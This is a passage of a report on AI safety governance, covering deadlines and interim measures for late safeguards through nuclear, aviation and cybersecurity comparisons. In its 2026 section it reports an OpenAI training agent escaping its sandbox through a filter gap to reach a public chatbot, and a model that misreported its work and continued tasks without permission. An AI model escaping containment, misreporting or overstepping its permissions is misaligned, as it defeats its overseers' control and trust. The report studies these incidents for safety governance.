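OpenAI's interim measure affected a product already in public use. In September 2025 the company promised a system that would estimate users' ages from how they use ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, it would apply the under-18 settings when in doubt about a user's age. Waters (2025), in *OpenAI Developing Teen Version of ChatGPT with Parental Controls*, reported that OpenAI was also developing a separate teen version, with controls that would let parents set hours when their children couldn't use it.

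OpenAI released the parental controls first, on September 29, less than two weeks after its *Building towards age prediction* (2025). A parent invites a teenager to link accounts, and once the teenager accepts, ChatGPT reduces graphic content, sexual or violent roleplay, and some other material. Teenagers can't turn this setting off. They can unlink the account, but then OpenAI notifies the parent. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) described the controls as the most effective way for parents to get these protections "in the meantime", and acknowledged that people could bypass them.

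The controls left a large gap as a substitute for age prediction, which is supposed to find teenagers who haven't told OpenAI their age, whatever their parents do. The controls protected only teenagers who agreed to link accounts and whose parents knew about the controls, and these were probably not the teenagers at greatest risk. The announcement didn't estimate how many families would take part. If 1 in 10 did, even perfect controls would not have protected the other 9 in 10 teenagers.

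OpenAI could have covered nearly everyone by applying the teen settings to every account until the user proved their age. That would have restricted a very large number of adults and pushed many of them to hand over identity documents. The company was right to see this as a real drawback, but a narrower measure, such as applying only the self-harm content limits to everyone, would have burdened adults much less.

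OpenAI began rolling out age prediction on January 20, 2026, eighteen weeks after the September 16 announcement. It was due in the European Union a few weeks later (Panzer, 2026, *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users*). OpenAI had promised it only "over the coming months", so there is no deadline for judging whether it was late. The system uses signals such as account age and the times of day when someone is active. *Our approach to age prediction* (OpenAI, 2026) states that the company applies the safer settings when it isn't confident of a user's age, and that adults whom the system misjudges can restore full access with a selfie.

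The system makes mistakes in both directions. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* described adults stuck in teen mode, some of whom saw the age check as an invasion of privacy. Mistaking minors for adults is more serious. The Decoder, citing a Wall Street Journal report, said that the system took roughly 12% of minors for adults and that ChatGPT had about 100 million under-age users a week. If that rate held for all of them, the system would miss about 12 million. The promise to err on the side of caution when the system is unsure doesn't protect teenagers whom it confidently classifies as adults.

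OpenAI had also planned an "adult mode" that would allow erotic content. According to The Decoder, it postponed the launch indefinitely but maintained that the feature was still coming. Holding back a feature that depends on an unreliable safeguard is one of the better interim measures, because users lose nothing they already had. ChatGPT for Teens launched on August 18, 2026, eleven months after OpenAI first described it. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) states that the company automatically places users in the teen version if they give an age of 13 to 17 or if its system estimates that they are under 18.

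### Fire watches that lasted for years

Interim measures can stay in place long after any reasonable repair schedule would have ended, as fire watches at US nuclear plants show. US rules require plants to protect the cables they need for a safe shutdown, for example with a wrapping that can withstand fire for one or three hours. In the late 1980s a widely used wrapping began failing its tests, and many plants posted fire watches until they could fix the problem.

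GAO reported in *Nuclear Safety* (2008) that some plants had relied on interim measures for years. One had used fire watches for more than five years instead of replacing faulty seals in its fire barriers. NRC guidance was to make repairs as quickly as possible, but it set no time limit. The agency also had no central list of the measures in use, so it couldn't easily tell how many had become semi-permanent.

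At another plant, staff found between 1992 and 1995 that the fireproof coating on many steel beams was too thin. They repaired most of the areas, and in 1997 they posted hourly fire watches in the remaining three. NRC inspectors found in 2004 that those three areas still needed repairs. The plant attributed the delay to high radiation in those areas and planned to finish in 2005. The NRC judged that the delay had very low safety significance, partly because the watches were in place, and did not treat it as a violation.

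GAO recommended that the NRC set a limit on how long plants could use interim measures, identify the measures that had exceeded it, and set deadlines for resolving them. The NRC declined. According to its *Historical References*, it told Congress in April 2009 that adequate measures give comparable protection "regardless of how long those compensatory measures are employed". GAO closed the recommendation as not implemented.

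The NRC's argument holds if a fire watch protects a plant exactly as well as the missing barrier, because then the watch adds no risk however long it lasts. But NRC officials had also told GAO that they preferred barriers because they are more reliable than human actions. If a watch is even slightly worse than a barrier, using one for five years adds sixty times as much risk as using it for one month.

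The agency did start to count long-term measures, a label it applied after 18 months. GAO's *Oversight and Status of Implementing a Risk-Informed Approach to Fire Safety* (2012) reported that the number of plant areas relying on them rose between June and December 2011. NRC officials first expected the number to fall after a November 2012 deadline for fixing a related electrical problem, but by August 2012 they were no longer sure it would.

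In 2017 the Union of Concerned Scientists and another campaign group, Beyond Nuclear, petitioned the NRC for a binding maximum. The Union's *Ad Hoc Fire Protection at Nuclear Plants Not Good Enough* listed a dozen reactors that still met neither the old fire rules nor the newer alternative. The NRC rejected the petition in April 2020, arguing in *Fire Protection Compensatory Measures* that plants had several other layers of protection and that its inspectors knew which measures were in use. It added that most long-running measures came from a few issues with their own deadlines, after which it could consider enforcement.

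The safety record gives the NRC some support. Plants reported 125 fires from 1995 to 2007, and the agency classified all of them as having limited safety significance. This suggests the overall system coped well with ordinary fires, but it is weaker evidence about fire watches, because the barriers they replaced exist mainly for rare, severe fires.

A fire watch can also become less strict while it remains in place. In 1995 inspectors found that a plant had rewritten its procedure so that one "continuous" watch could patrol several fire areas. Petitioners said this meant a check every 15 to 20 minutes, and the NRC later concluded that the plant hadn't justified the change. In 2009 inspectors at a plant saw a grinder throwing sparks four or five feet with no fire watch present, because a 2003 revision of the procedure had dropped the requirement for that kind of tool. In both cases the plant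 had loosened its written procedure, so staff could follow it and still leave an area unwatched.

### Checking an interim measure

The coding agent's company decides to require staff approval for risky commands, and assumes that this will halve the rate of serious harm. Before relying on that assumption, it tests the reviewers with planted commands that look dangerous but are harmless. Suppose the reviewers refuse 35 of 50, or 70%. With so small a sample, the true refusal rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 81%.

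The company also has to measure coverage, because reviewers can refuse only what reaches them. It searches June's logs for dangerous commands and finds that its rule for choosing risky ones would have sent 7 in 10 to a reviewer. The share of dangerous commands stopped is then

*share stopped = share that reaches a reviewer × share that reviewers refuse*

or 0.7 × 0.7, which is 49%. If serious harm follows the same pattern, the assumption of a half was about right. With the uncertainty in the first test, though, it could be anywhere from 39% to 57%. If the reviewers had refused only 20 of the 50 commands, the approvals would have stopped just 28%, and the risk budget would run out sooner.

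A restriction on tools needs a different test, because the agent may find a way around it. Anthropic asks outside testers to have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox's settings and then try to escape. It asks them to do this under close supervision, without internet access, and ideally inside a second sandbox, and to verify the settings before every evaluation. The coding agent's company could have the agent try to open a forbidden folder on a test computer, and repeat the test after each software update.

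Interim measures can interfere with each other, so the company should test them together as well as separately, as the Frontier Model Forum recommends for safeguards in general. For example, if the staff who review commands also handle the malware filter's alerts, making the filter stricter will leave them less time for each command. Both measures might pass their own tests but fail when used together at busy times.

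The company also needs to choose an end date for the measure before it starts. Halving the rate of serious harm cuts the added risk by more than half, because the risk budget excludes harm that would happen even with the monitor. With approvals, the budget therefore lasts from July 1 until late August instead of about three weeks, so the company might choose August 15. If the monitor passes its test before then, the approvals can stop. Otherwise, the company has to reassess whether they are still good enough, and it keeps them in place while it decides. Anthropic also tied the end of a temporary measure to results when it moved staff to security work in April. It set strict criteria that each team had to meet before returning to its old job.

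The company adds the measure to its mitigation record, with an explicit list of what it doesn't cover.

| Field | Approval of risky commands |
|---|---|
| Stands in for | Action monitor, due July 1 |
| What reviewers see | Single commands that delete files, install software or read stored passwords |
| Coverage | 7 in 10 dangerous commands, from June's logs |
| Test result | Reviewers refused 35 of 50 planted commands |
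| Not covered | Damage from a series of harmless-looking commands, and commands inside scripts that the agent wrote earlier |
| Who may change the rule | Chief product officer, as risk owner |
| Ends | When the monitor passes its test, with a new decision on August 15 if it hasn't |

The row on who may change the rule is meant to prevent the kind of unannounced changes that weakened the fire watches. If reviewers fall behind and someone proposes sending them fewer commands, the risk owner has to approve the change, and the company has to measure coverage again. The "not covered" row may show that a second measure is needed. Here, copying files before the agent changes them would let customers recover from a harmful series of commands, even if each command looked harmless to reviewers.

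## Deciding whether to continue, restrict or withdraw the system

The coding agent's company has staff approve risky commands, and it could also make the agent copy files before changing them. Someone still has to decide whether to keep the agent in service with these interim measures but without its monitor, restrict it to fewer customers or functions, or withdraw it.

### A test for each choice

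The company should continue only if the residual risk, counting the interim measures, will stay within what the assessors accepted until the monitor is likely to be working. With approvals in place, the company will stay within its risk budget from July 1 until late August. But the engineers' shortest realistic forecast for the monitor is two months, so even if they meet it, the budget will run out about a week before the monitor is working.

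The table shows how long the budget would last under each option if file copies prevent half of the serious harm that the approvals miss.

| Choice from July 1 | Added risk in July | Budget runs out |
|---|---|---|
| Continue with no interim measure | 0.019 | July 22 |
| Continue with approvals | 0.007 | Late August |
| Continue with approvals and file copies | 0.001 | Mid-January |
| Use both measures and take no new customers | 0.001 | The following June |
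| Withdraw the agent | 0 | Never |

The engineers gave a 50% chance of finishing by the end of August, 30% by the end of October and 20% by the end of February. Approvals and file copies together keep the company within budget through the end of October, but not through the end of February. To stay within budget through February, the company must also stop taking new customers. If it does so at the end of September, the budget lasts until mid-March. The company can therefore continue for three months and then restrict the agent, provided it records the restriction date now.

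These dates are less certain than they look. The estimated rate of serious harm is 0.005 a month with both measures and 0.004 with the monitor, so a small error in either estimate changes the difference a lot. If the copies prevent only 40% of the remaining harm, the added risk doubles and the budget runs out in early November.

If continuing fails the test, the company should look for the mildest restriction that keeps the risk within the budget for the longest delay it considers plausible. If it can't put one in place in time, it should withdraw the agent. It should also withdraw the agent if the possible harm is severe and the company no longer has the evidence to estimate the risk, for example because the logs are missing too. Raising the budget so that the agent can stay is a new decision to accept more risk, and the company shouldn't record it as continuing under the old budget.

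### Measure 4.2 of the EU code

European rules contain a similar test for the most advanced models. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", meaning they could cause harm on a very large scale. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply. The independent experts who led its drafting assumed that these duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

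Under Measure 4.2 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a company may go on developing, supplying or using a model only if it finds the systemic risks acceptable. If the risks are not acceptable, or it is "reasonably foreseeable" that they soon won't be, the company must keep the model off the market, restrict it, withdraw it or recall it, as necessary. It must also add mitigations and repeat the risk assessment before proceeding. For AI systems, the EU AI Act uses "withdrawal" to mean stopping further supply and "recall" to mean taking back or disabling what customers already have.

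The part about foreseeable risks matters most when a mitigation is late. A company that learns in July that an essential filter won't arrive until October can't wait until the risk passes the limit in August to act. If the code applied to the coding agent, the company would have to act on July 1, because the assessors can already see that approvals alone won't keep the risk within the limit until the filter arrives.

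The code also makes it harder for a company to describe a delay as a surprise. In its report to the regulator, the company must list the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting the risk would no longer hold, and a delay to an essential mitigation is an obvious example. The safety margin must account for how accurate similar assessments were in the past, so a company whose safeguards usually arrive late has a reason to set a larger one.

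Measure 4.2 is weaker than it first appears because each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. The code also doesn't define "soon", and it lets companies describe the risk in words such as "moderate". A company with vague criteria could run a system for months without a planned filter and still judge the risk acceptable. A written risk budget would make that much harder.

### Who should decide

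The person responsible for the late mitigation should supply evidence for this decision but not make it, because their forecast of "two more weeks" is also an argument for continuing. The mitigation record names a separate risk owner for the same reason. The coding agent's head of engineering also knows much less about how many customers the agent has, or what else protects them.

The company's risk owner is the chief product officer, who isn't a neutral judge either, because they answer for sales. A restriction reduces sales immediately, while the harm it prevents may never happen anyway. One remedy is to make restricting easier than continuing. Any senior member of the safety team could restrict the agent at once, but continuing beyond the risk budget would need approval from someone who doesn't answer for the product's revenue. Continuing would need the extra approval because a customer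 could lose a database if that decision is wrong, while a mistaken restriction annoys customers for a day or two.

The leading developers all assign the final decision to people above the engineering team. At Google DeepMind, a governance body decides. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to hold the company to its public mission.

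Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, company leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the result. The group can recommend approving a release, testing further or strengthening the protections, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*.

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before it moves to outside customers. The review before staff use is an improvement, because a model can do damage inside a company long before anyone sells it. But the document is less definite about the advisory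 group, with which OpenAI "may" review its decisions.

These rules mostly take effect at a release, a new stage of development or a scheduled report. If a safeguard is late on a model that customers already use, someone has to notice and alert the people who decide whether to continue, restrict or withdraw it. This step can be automatic if the mitigation record lists those people and the date on which they must meet.

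### The argument that rivals pose the same risk

A company whose planned mitigation is delayed may argue that withdrawing its system would achieve little, because customers would move to a rival that is just as dangerous. Anthropic calls this kind of reasoning marginal risk analysis.

Suppose the coding agent's company withdraws it and 70% of the work moves to rival agents. At June's level of use, the unmonitored agent caused 0.02 serious incidents a month. If the rival agents have no monitor either, they will cause 0.014 a month doing that work, so withdrawal prevents only 0.006. If they have monitors, they will cause about 0.003, and withdrawal prevents about 0.017. The argument therefore depends on how much work would move and how safe the rival agents are, and the company can investigate both.

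When each company estimates only the effect of withdrawing its own agent, it misses most of the benefit of companies withdrawing together. Suppose ten companies each have an unmonitored agent like this one, and each correctly finds that withdrawing alone would prevent 0.006 incidents a month. Those estimates add up to 0.06, but withdrawing all ten agents would prevent 0.2 incidents a month if customers then did the work without such agents.

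Anthropic says it allows the argument because, if one developer paused to add safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The company wrote that this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for.

Under Anthropic's policy, if the company judges that the risk across the industry is high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, its Risk Report must compare its models and mitigations with those of competitors. The report must also explain how the comparison affected the decision, what benefits continuing would bring, and what Anthropic did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the marginal-risk argument plays "a major role", the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both explicitly approve the report. The policy doesn't specify who judges whether the role is major, which leaves the chief executive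 and the Responsible Scaling Officer some room to avoid the extra approval.

The policy also requires more caution when Anthropic has a clear lead. If Anthropic has a model that could automate AI research and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. Anthropic admits it will often lack the information to know whether it is in this situation.

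Other rules use similar reasoning. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI reserved the right in 2025 to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that the overall risk did not increase. The EU code exempts a model from the code's security commitment if anyone can already download a more capable one. This exemption is easier to defend than one based on a forecast about competitors, because outsiders can test the downloadable model.

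Critics think such clauses help keep the race going. Rodriguez (2026) argues in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that no company wants to slow down first, even if all of them would prefer a slower pace, because a company can lose customers, investors and researchers with each week of restraint. According to Rodriguez, OpenAI released its Astra model even though the people who tested it had told the company that they couldn't determine whether it was safe.

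The blogger thezvi objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's own progress pushes others to race. If that is right, it weakens a basic premise of the marginal-risk argument, because Anthropic defines marginal risk relative to the risks that other systems "unavoidably" pose, and a risk that Anthropic helps to create by competing is not entirely unavoidable.

In reply, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a leading company can also pull its rivals towards better practices. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of its safety practices attracted them, and Amodei reports that rivals then take more interest in those practices. He rejects a general pause, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He promises, however, that Anthropic would stop if it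 concluded that it couldn't build AI safely. As thezvi points out, Amodei doesn't explain how the company would reach that conclusion.

Nobody can prove whether rivals would replace a withdrawn system, but withdrawing some systems leaves no gap for them to fill. If Anthropic stops an unmonitored agent from working on the company's training systems, no competitor's agent takes its place, so concern about rivals doesn't justify leaving that agent running.

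### Pauses and delays in 2026

OpenAI's training pause in September 2026 is a good example of acting when a safety case fails. In July, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI then tightened its test security. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that those upgrades were insufficient.

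On September 20, an agent in training was using a stored copy of the web to look for information about a person. Its search tool returned irrelevant results, so the agent tried to reach other search engines. It eventually found a gap in the filter on internet address lookups and used it to reach a public chatbot.

According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, the safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. OpenAI stopped the model's training run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It required a confirmed repair and further attempts to break the system before resuming. The pause ended on October 1. OpenAI decided not to resume training the model involved, although the training process had correctly penalised its behaviour.

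An earlier pause, in August, was also meant to last until a standard was met. OpenAI had stopped two weeks of training and held back its largest planned run because Astra might have reached a critical level of hacking ability. Amelia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, said the pause would last "as long as it takes" to meet the new requirements (Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*). Under a rule like this, a late safeguard delays the people who want to use the model, so they have a reason to help finish it. If the product stays in service, only the people exposed to the risk have that reason, and they usually don't know about the delay.

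OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, reported that the model was less honest than its predecessor in telling users what it had done, and that it continued with tasks without asking permission. Cancelling the release was costly, but much easier than withdrawing a model that millions of people already used. OpenAI could keep selling the predecessor and hoped to reuse the same base model.

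On November 30, Anthropic announced that it was delaying the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The purpose was to improve security and alignment, and Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay (WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. According to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*, it has been moving well over 100 people to work on security, alignment and monitoring while smaller-scale research continues.

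The delay may postpone dangerous capabilities by much less than six weeks, because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues. But Anthropic also wanted the time to protect the model before training it. If that work prevents someone from stealing the model, the delay could be worthwhile even if it doesn't postpone dangerous capabilities at all.

The second measure is closer to the coding agent's problem. Anthropic is withholding some new frontier models from general release until its systems for detecting and preventing misuse are better, so the public isn't exposed to those models while the filters are unfinished. The hold doesn't apply to models already in service. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* noted that the company had kept releasing models in recent months, including updates to its most advanced ones. Weaker models may not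 need the better filters, but Anthropic would have to show this for each model.

Outsiders can't easily check either measure. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the software engineer's blog Tech Trenches, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date and that Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough. The post still accepts that some delay occurred, because Anthropic's stock market filing disclosed one of more than a month, and a false statement there carries legal risk. Anthropic has begun embedding outside evaluators, who could in principle confirm such dates, but thezvi complains that they lack the full employee-like access the company promised.

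All these decisions mainly concern models in training or not yet on general sale, so they are weak evidence of what a developer would do if a safeguard for a popular product were late.

### What withdrawal costs

In the clearest recent case of a withdrawal from service, OpenAI began rolling back an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, three days after releasing it on April 25, 2025. The new version flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI later acknowledged that some of its expert testers had thought the model's behaviour seemed slightly off. It had released the update anyway because its other tests and a trial with users had gone well.

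The rollback was relatively easy because the previous version had been running only days earlier and few people had come to rely on the new one. Removing GPT-4o was much harder. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users objected that the company brought it back for paying customers within days. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in February 2026, after about two weeks' notice. Users protested again, although OpenAI said only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day.

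Some of those users were attached to GPT-4o as a companion, and losing it upset them. A company that withdraws a model because a safeguard is late should expect similar protests, although OpenAI was retiring GPT-4o for other reasons. Such a company can prepare by telling customers before they sign up which functions it may switch off and why.

Business customers build a system into their own work, so suddenly cutting off access can cause harm. If the coding agent's company does this, it may interrupt an agent halfway through moving a customer's database, which could cause the damage the company is trying to prevent. It's usually better to block new tasks first, let running ones reach a safe stopping point, and leave customers able to read and export their work. But if an agent is destroying files, the company should stop it immediately.

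Some customers can't switch quickly even with notice. For example, a hospital that uses a model to sort urgent messages may no longer have enough staff to sort them by hand. The developer should identify such customers before it needs to withdraw the system, since it may be able to keep a narrow, closely monitored service running for them while withdrawing the system from everyone else. That exception needs its own risk estimate, because a small group of customers can still account for much of the possible harm.

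### Models that cannot be recalled

A developer can't withdraw an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run, because it can't delete the copies people already have. It can stop offering the download, ask hosting sites to remove their copies, and publish a safer version. The EU code lists initially withholding a model's parameters as one possible mitigation, but this makes sense only before the developer publishes them.

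If a developer publishes a downloadable model in June and a version with better safeguards in October, careful users will switch to the new version, but someone who wants to misuse the model will keep the June copy. The added risk from the delay therefore keeps accumulating after October, for as long as the June copy is useful. Even a safeguard that arrives on time may not last, because people can retrain a downloaded model to remove it.

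A developer should not publish a model's parameters while an essential mitigation inside the model is still only planned. A mitigation outside the model can still help if it comes late. For example, if a developer publishes a model in June and a tool that helps companies detect attacks written with it arrives in October, the tool would protect them from then on, whichever version of the model the attacker used. But it can't undo attacks that succeeded in the meantime, so the developer has to account for those four months of exposure before it publishes the model.

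## Setting a deadline, granting extensions and closing the matter

The coding agent's risk budget runs out on day 52 after release if the company does nothing, and around day 84 if staff approve the risky commands. These dates are useful only if the company has already agreed what will happen when they arrive. Airlines, US government agencies and offshore oil operators keep equipment running with known faults, under rules on how long a fault may last and who can allow more time.

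### The minimum equipment list

In the United States, everything on an airliner that affects its airworthiness must work before takeoff, unless the airline's minimum equipment list makes an exception. The FAA's *Development and Use of an Operator's MEL, NEF Program, and CDL* (2023) explains how these lists work. They leave out wings and engines, since no flight can do without them.

The manufacturer proposes a master list for each type of aircraft, and a board of FAA specialists develops it. Each airline then writes its own version, which can be stricter than the master list but not looser, and the FAA approves it. This happens before anything breaks, so a mechanic with a full aircraft at the gate doesn't have to decide whether a broken landing light matters.

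Each entry comes with operating conditions. For example, an aircraft with broken de-icing equipment might be allowed to fly only where ice won't form. The FAA won't approve vague conditions such as "may be inoperative provided procedures do not require its use". An AI company's promise to "monitor closely" until a filter is in place would also be too vague by this standard.

Entries also have a repair category, which sets the time allowed.

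| Category | Time allowed | Extension the airline can grant itself |
|---|---|---|
| A | Set separately for each item | None |
| B | 3 days | One, of up to 3 days |
| C | 10 days | One, of up to 10 days |
| D | 120 days | None |

These are consecutive calendar days, starting the day after someone records the fault. An airline that grants itself an extension should tell the FAA within 24 hours, and the FAA can withdraw the privilege if the airline abuses it. The airline must ask the FAA for any further extension, and for any extension in categories A and D. The European agency, EASA, has similar rules, but its model text for master lists allows a one-time extension in category D as well as B and C.

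### One fault from discovery to repair

Suppose a mechanic finds at 10 a.m. on January 26 that an aircraft's landing light doesn't work. The mechanic records the fault in the aircraft's log, works out what has failed, and checks the airline's list, which puts the light in category C on condition that the aircraft flies only by day. The airline has until the end of February 5 to repair the light.

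Before the next flight, the mechanic carries out any maintenance procedure in the entry, such as securing the switch, and puts a notice beside it. The dispatcher plans a flight that lands before dark and writes the restriction on the flight's release papers. The crew must also accept the aircraft in this condition. Meanwhile, a supervisor reviews the reason for the delay, its length so far and the expected repair date.

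If the new light hasn't arrived by February 5, the airline can use its single extension, which lasts until February 15 at the latest. After that, the aircraft stays on the ground unless the FAA grants more time. The daytime restriction applies throughout, so the airline loses its evening flights until it repairs the light. This gives the airline a reason to make the repair quickly even when the deadline is far off.

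The rules are less exact when several items fail at once. The FAA expects staff to consider how the failures affect one another and what would happen if something else failed in flight. According to EASA's model text, a master list is unlikely to cover every combination, so the airline has to consider how the faults interact and how much extra work they give the crew. Neither agency's document sets a maximum number of faults, but the airline's supervisors have to review the number of postponed repairs on each aircraft, so they should notice when repairs accumulate.

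### CISA's deadlines for software flaws

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) sets repair deadlines for flaws in the software that civilian federal agencies use. Since 2021 it has kept a public catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. CISA issued the current directive on these deadlines, *BOD 26-04* (2026), on June 10, replacing two older ones. It wrote the directive partly because attackers' use of AI may shorten the time between a patch's release and the first attacks. Agencies have until December 7, 2026 to start meeting the directive's timelines.

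The deadline depends on whether the flaw is in the catalogue, whether outsiders can reach the affected system over a public network, whether an attacker can automate the whole attack, and whether a successful attack gives total control of the system. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* lists all 16 combinations of these factors, each with one of four deadlines.

| Time allowed | Flaws it applies to |
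|---|---|
| 3 days | At least three of the four factors apply |
| 14 days | The flaw is in the catalogue and at most one other factor applies, or the system is publicly exposed and the attack is either automatable or gives total control |
| 60 days | Public exposure is the only factor, or the attack is automatable but the system is not exposed and the flaw is not in the catalogue |
| Next major upgrade | No factor applies, or only total control does |

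If a flaw in the three-day group is in the catalogue and gives total control, the agency must also check whether someone has already broken in.

The deadline can move when the facts change, for example if an agency takes the system off the internet, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. In the table, disconnecting the system moves the deadline from 3 days to 60 for a flaw that attackers have not yet used but that meets the other three conditions. If the flaw is also in the catalogue, the deadline stays at 3 days even after the system is disconnected. An interim measure can therefore justify a longer deadline, but only if it removes enough of the danger.

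Sometimes no repair exists. In June 2025, CISA's *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog* listed a flaw in ASUS routers, some of which the maker might no longer support, with an instruction to stop using them. The standard instruction at the time was to apply the maker's mitigations or "discontinue use of the product if mitigations are unavailable". Voidly's copy of the catalog includes the same instruction in an entry due on November 16, 2026, so this requirement remained after the change of directive.

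Agencies get much longer to replace old hardware than the three days they get to patch some flaws. A separate directive from February 2026 covers devices at the edge of a network that no longer get security updates from their makers. Paganini (2026), in *CISA pushes Federal agencies to retire end-of-support edge devices*, reported that agencies have 12 to 18 months to replace them. The longer period presumably allows time to buy and install new equipment, but the old devices are no safer in the meantime.

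It isn't clear how well agencies will meet the new deadlines. CISA looked at one large agency and found that only 1% of its flaws had to be fixed within three days, while about 60% could wait for the next upgrade. But Federal News Network's *AI directive focuses patching efforts on 'highest risk' vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that Tod Beardsley, who used to run the catalogue, wrote on LinkedIn that he was "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies could manage three days. A CISA official replied to such doubts that CISA had avoided a 24-hour limit because it wanted a deadline agencies could meet.

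While the old rules were in force, organisations fully fixed only 26% of the catalogue's flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and the median time for a full fix rose to 43 days, according to Verizon figures in CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. CISA's directives bind only federal agencies, but the figures cover other organisations too, so they don't show that binding deadlines fail. However, SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk* notes that the earlier directive had no penalty for agencies that missed its deadlines.

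### How offshore operators postpone maintenance

Offshore oil and gas operators make more of these decisions case by case. In British waters, they must identify their safety-critical equipment, which is equipment whose failure could cause or worsen a major accident, such as gas detectors, fire pumps and emergency shutdown valves. Suppose a shutdown valve is due for a test in March, but the test would stop production, so the operator wants to wait until a planned shutdown in June.

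Good practice is to assess the risk before the March date passes. The assessment covers the accident that the valve guards against, the valve's condition at its last test, the other equipment that would still work, and any restrictions needed until June. A technical authority, the engineer responsible for the standard of that kind of equipment, then approves or refuses the delay. The platform's manager is responsible for production. Separating the two roles helps only if people who want to keep the oil flowing cannot overrule the engineer's refusal.

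An approved postponement usually takes a job off the overdue list, so a platform can have little overdue work but a lot of postponed work. Anyone judging its condition needs both figures. The Norwegian regulator publishes the hours of overdue maintenance that operators report each year, and counts safety-critical equipment separately. There is no standard number of overdue hours at which a platform has to stop, so operators need to set their own limits. An AI company could also set a limit on the total risk from its late mitigations, including those with extensions, and grant no new extensions once it reaches that limit.

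### An illustrative table for the coding agent

The table below illustrates how the coding agent's company might combine these rules. Days 52 and 84 come from the company's risk budget, and another company would have to calculate its own. The 3 days for a patch come from CISA and the 120 days from aviation, and nobody has tested either figure on AI systems. "Risky commands" are those that delete files, install software or read stored passwords.

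| Class of mitigation | Time allowed | Conditions of operation | Who may extend, and how often | At expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essential, where its absence could lead to mass deaths | None | The function stays off | Nobody | The function stays off |
| Patch for a flaw that attackers already use | 3 days | Restrict the affected function at once and keep all logs | Nobody | Switch the function off |
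| Monitor and sandbox both missing | 3 days | No new customers | Nobody | Switch risky commands off |
| Essential, with no tested interim measure | Until day 52 | No new functions, and a new risk estimate after any model upgrade | Nobody, though a tested interim measure moves it to the next row | Switch risky commands off |
| Essential, with a tested interim measure | Until day 84 | As above, and reviewers pass a test with planted commands every two weeks | Head of safety once, then only the board | Switch risky commands off |
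| Useful but not essential | 120 days | The safeguards that it backs up all work | Risk owner, once | Drop it in writing, or reclassify it as essential |

The limit for losing both the monitor and the sandbox is short because each protects against the other's failures. With both missing in July, the company would use up the remaining 0.014 of its budget in under four days, compared with three weeks if only the monitor were missing.

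The last column is the most important because it names an action that will happen unless someone with the right authority stops it. If it were blank, reaching day 84 would only lead to a meeting, where the easiest thing to agree on would be another two weeks. For the monitor, the action is to switch off the risky commands rather than the whole agent, so customers could still use it to read and write code.

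### What a request for more time would have to prove

Suppose the company introduced approvals on July 1 but skipped file copies. On August 15, the head of agent engineering asks to extend the day-84 deadline to September 30. Day 84 was nearly eight weeks after July 1, and the extension would add just over five, so the request meets the aviation rule that an extension can't be longer than the original period.

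The request has to show that the extra risk fits within the remaining risk budget. By August 15 the agent has used 0.0275 of its 0.03. With approvals as the only safeguard, it would use up the rest by day 84, so the company has to add another. If the company starts copying files on August 15, and the copies prevent half of the harm that reviewers miss, the agent adds about 0.0025 by the end of September, which is almost exactly what remains.

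Because of the delay in adding the copies, the budget would run out sooner. If the company had started them on July 1, the budget would have lasted until mid-January. If it waited until day 84 to request an extension, none of the budget would be left, and approving the extension would mean raising the budget. So a company should set the date for requesting an extension well before the deadline.

The head of engineering also has to prove that the copies prevent half of the remaining harm. If they prevent only 40%, the budget runs out around September 9. The engineers could replay harmful sequences of commands on test computers and count how often a customer could recover everything. But if the customer could do so in 50 of 100 replays, the true share could be from about 40% to 60%. The engineers would need about 400 replays to narrow this to within five percentage points. If there isn't time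 for that many, the head of safety should grant the extension only to September 9.

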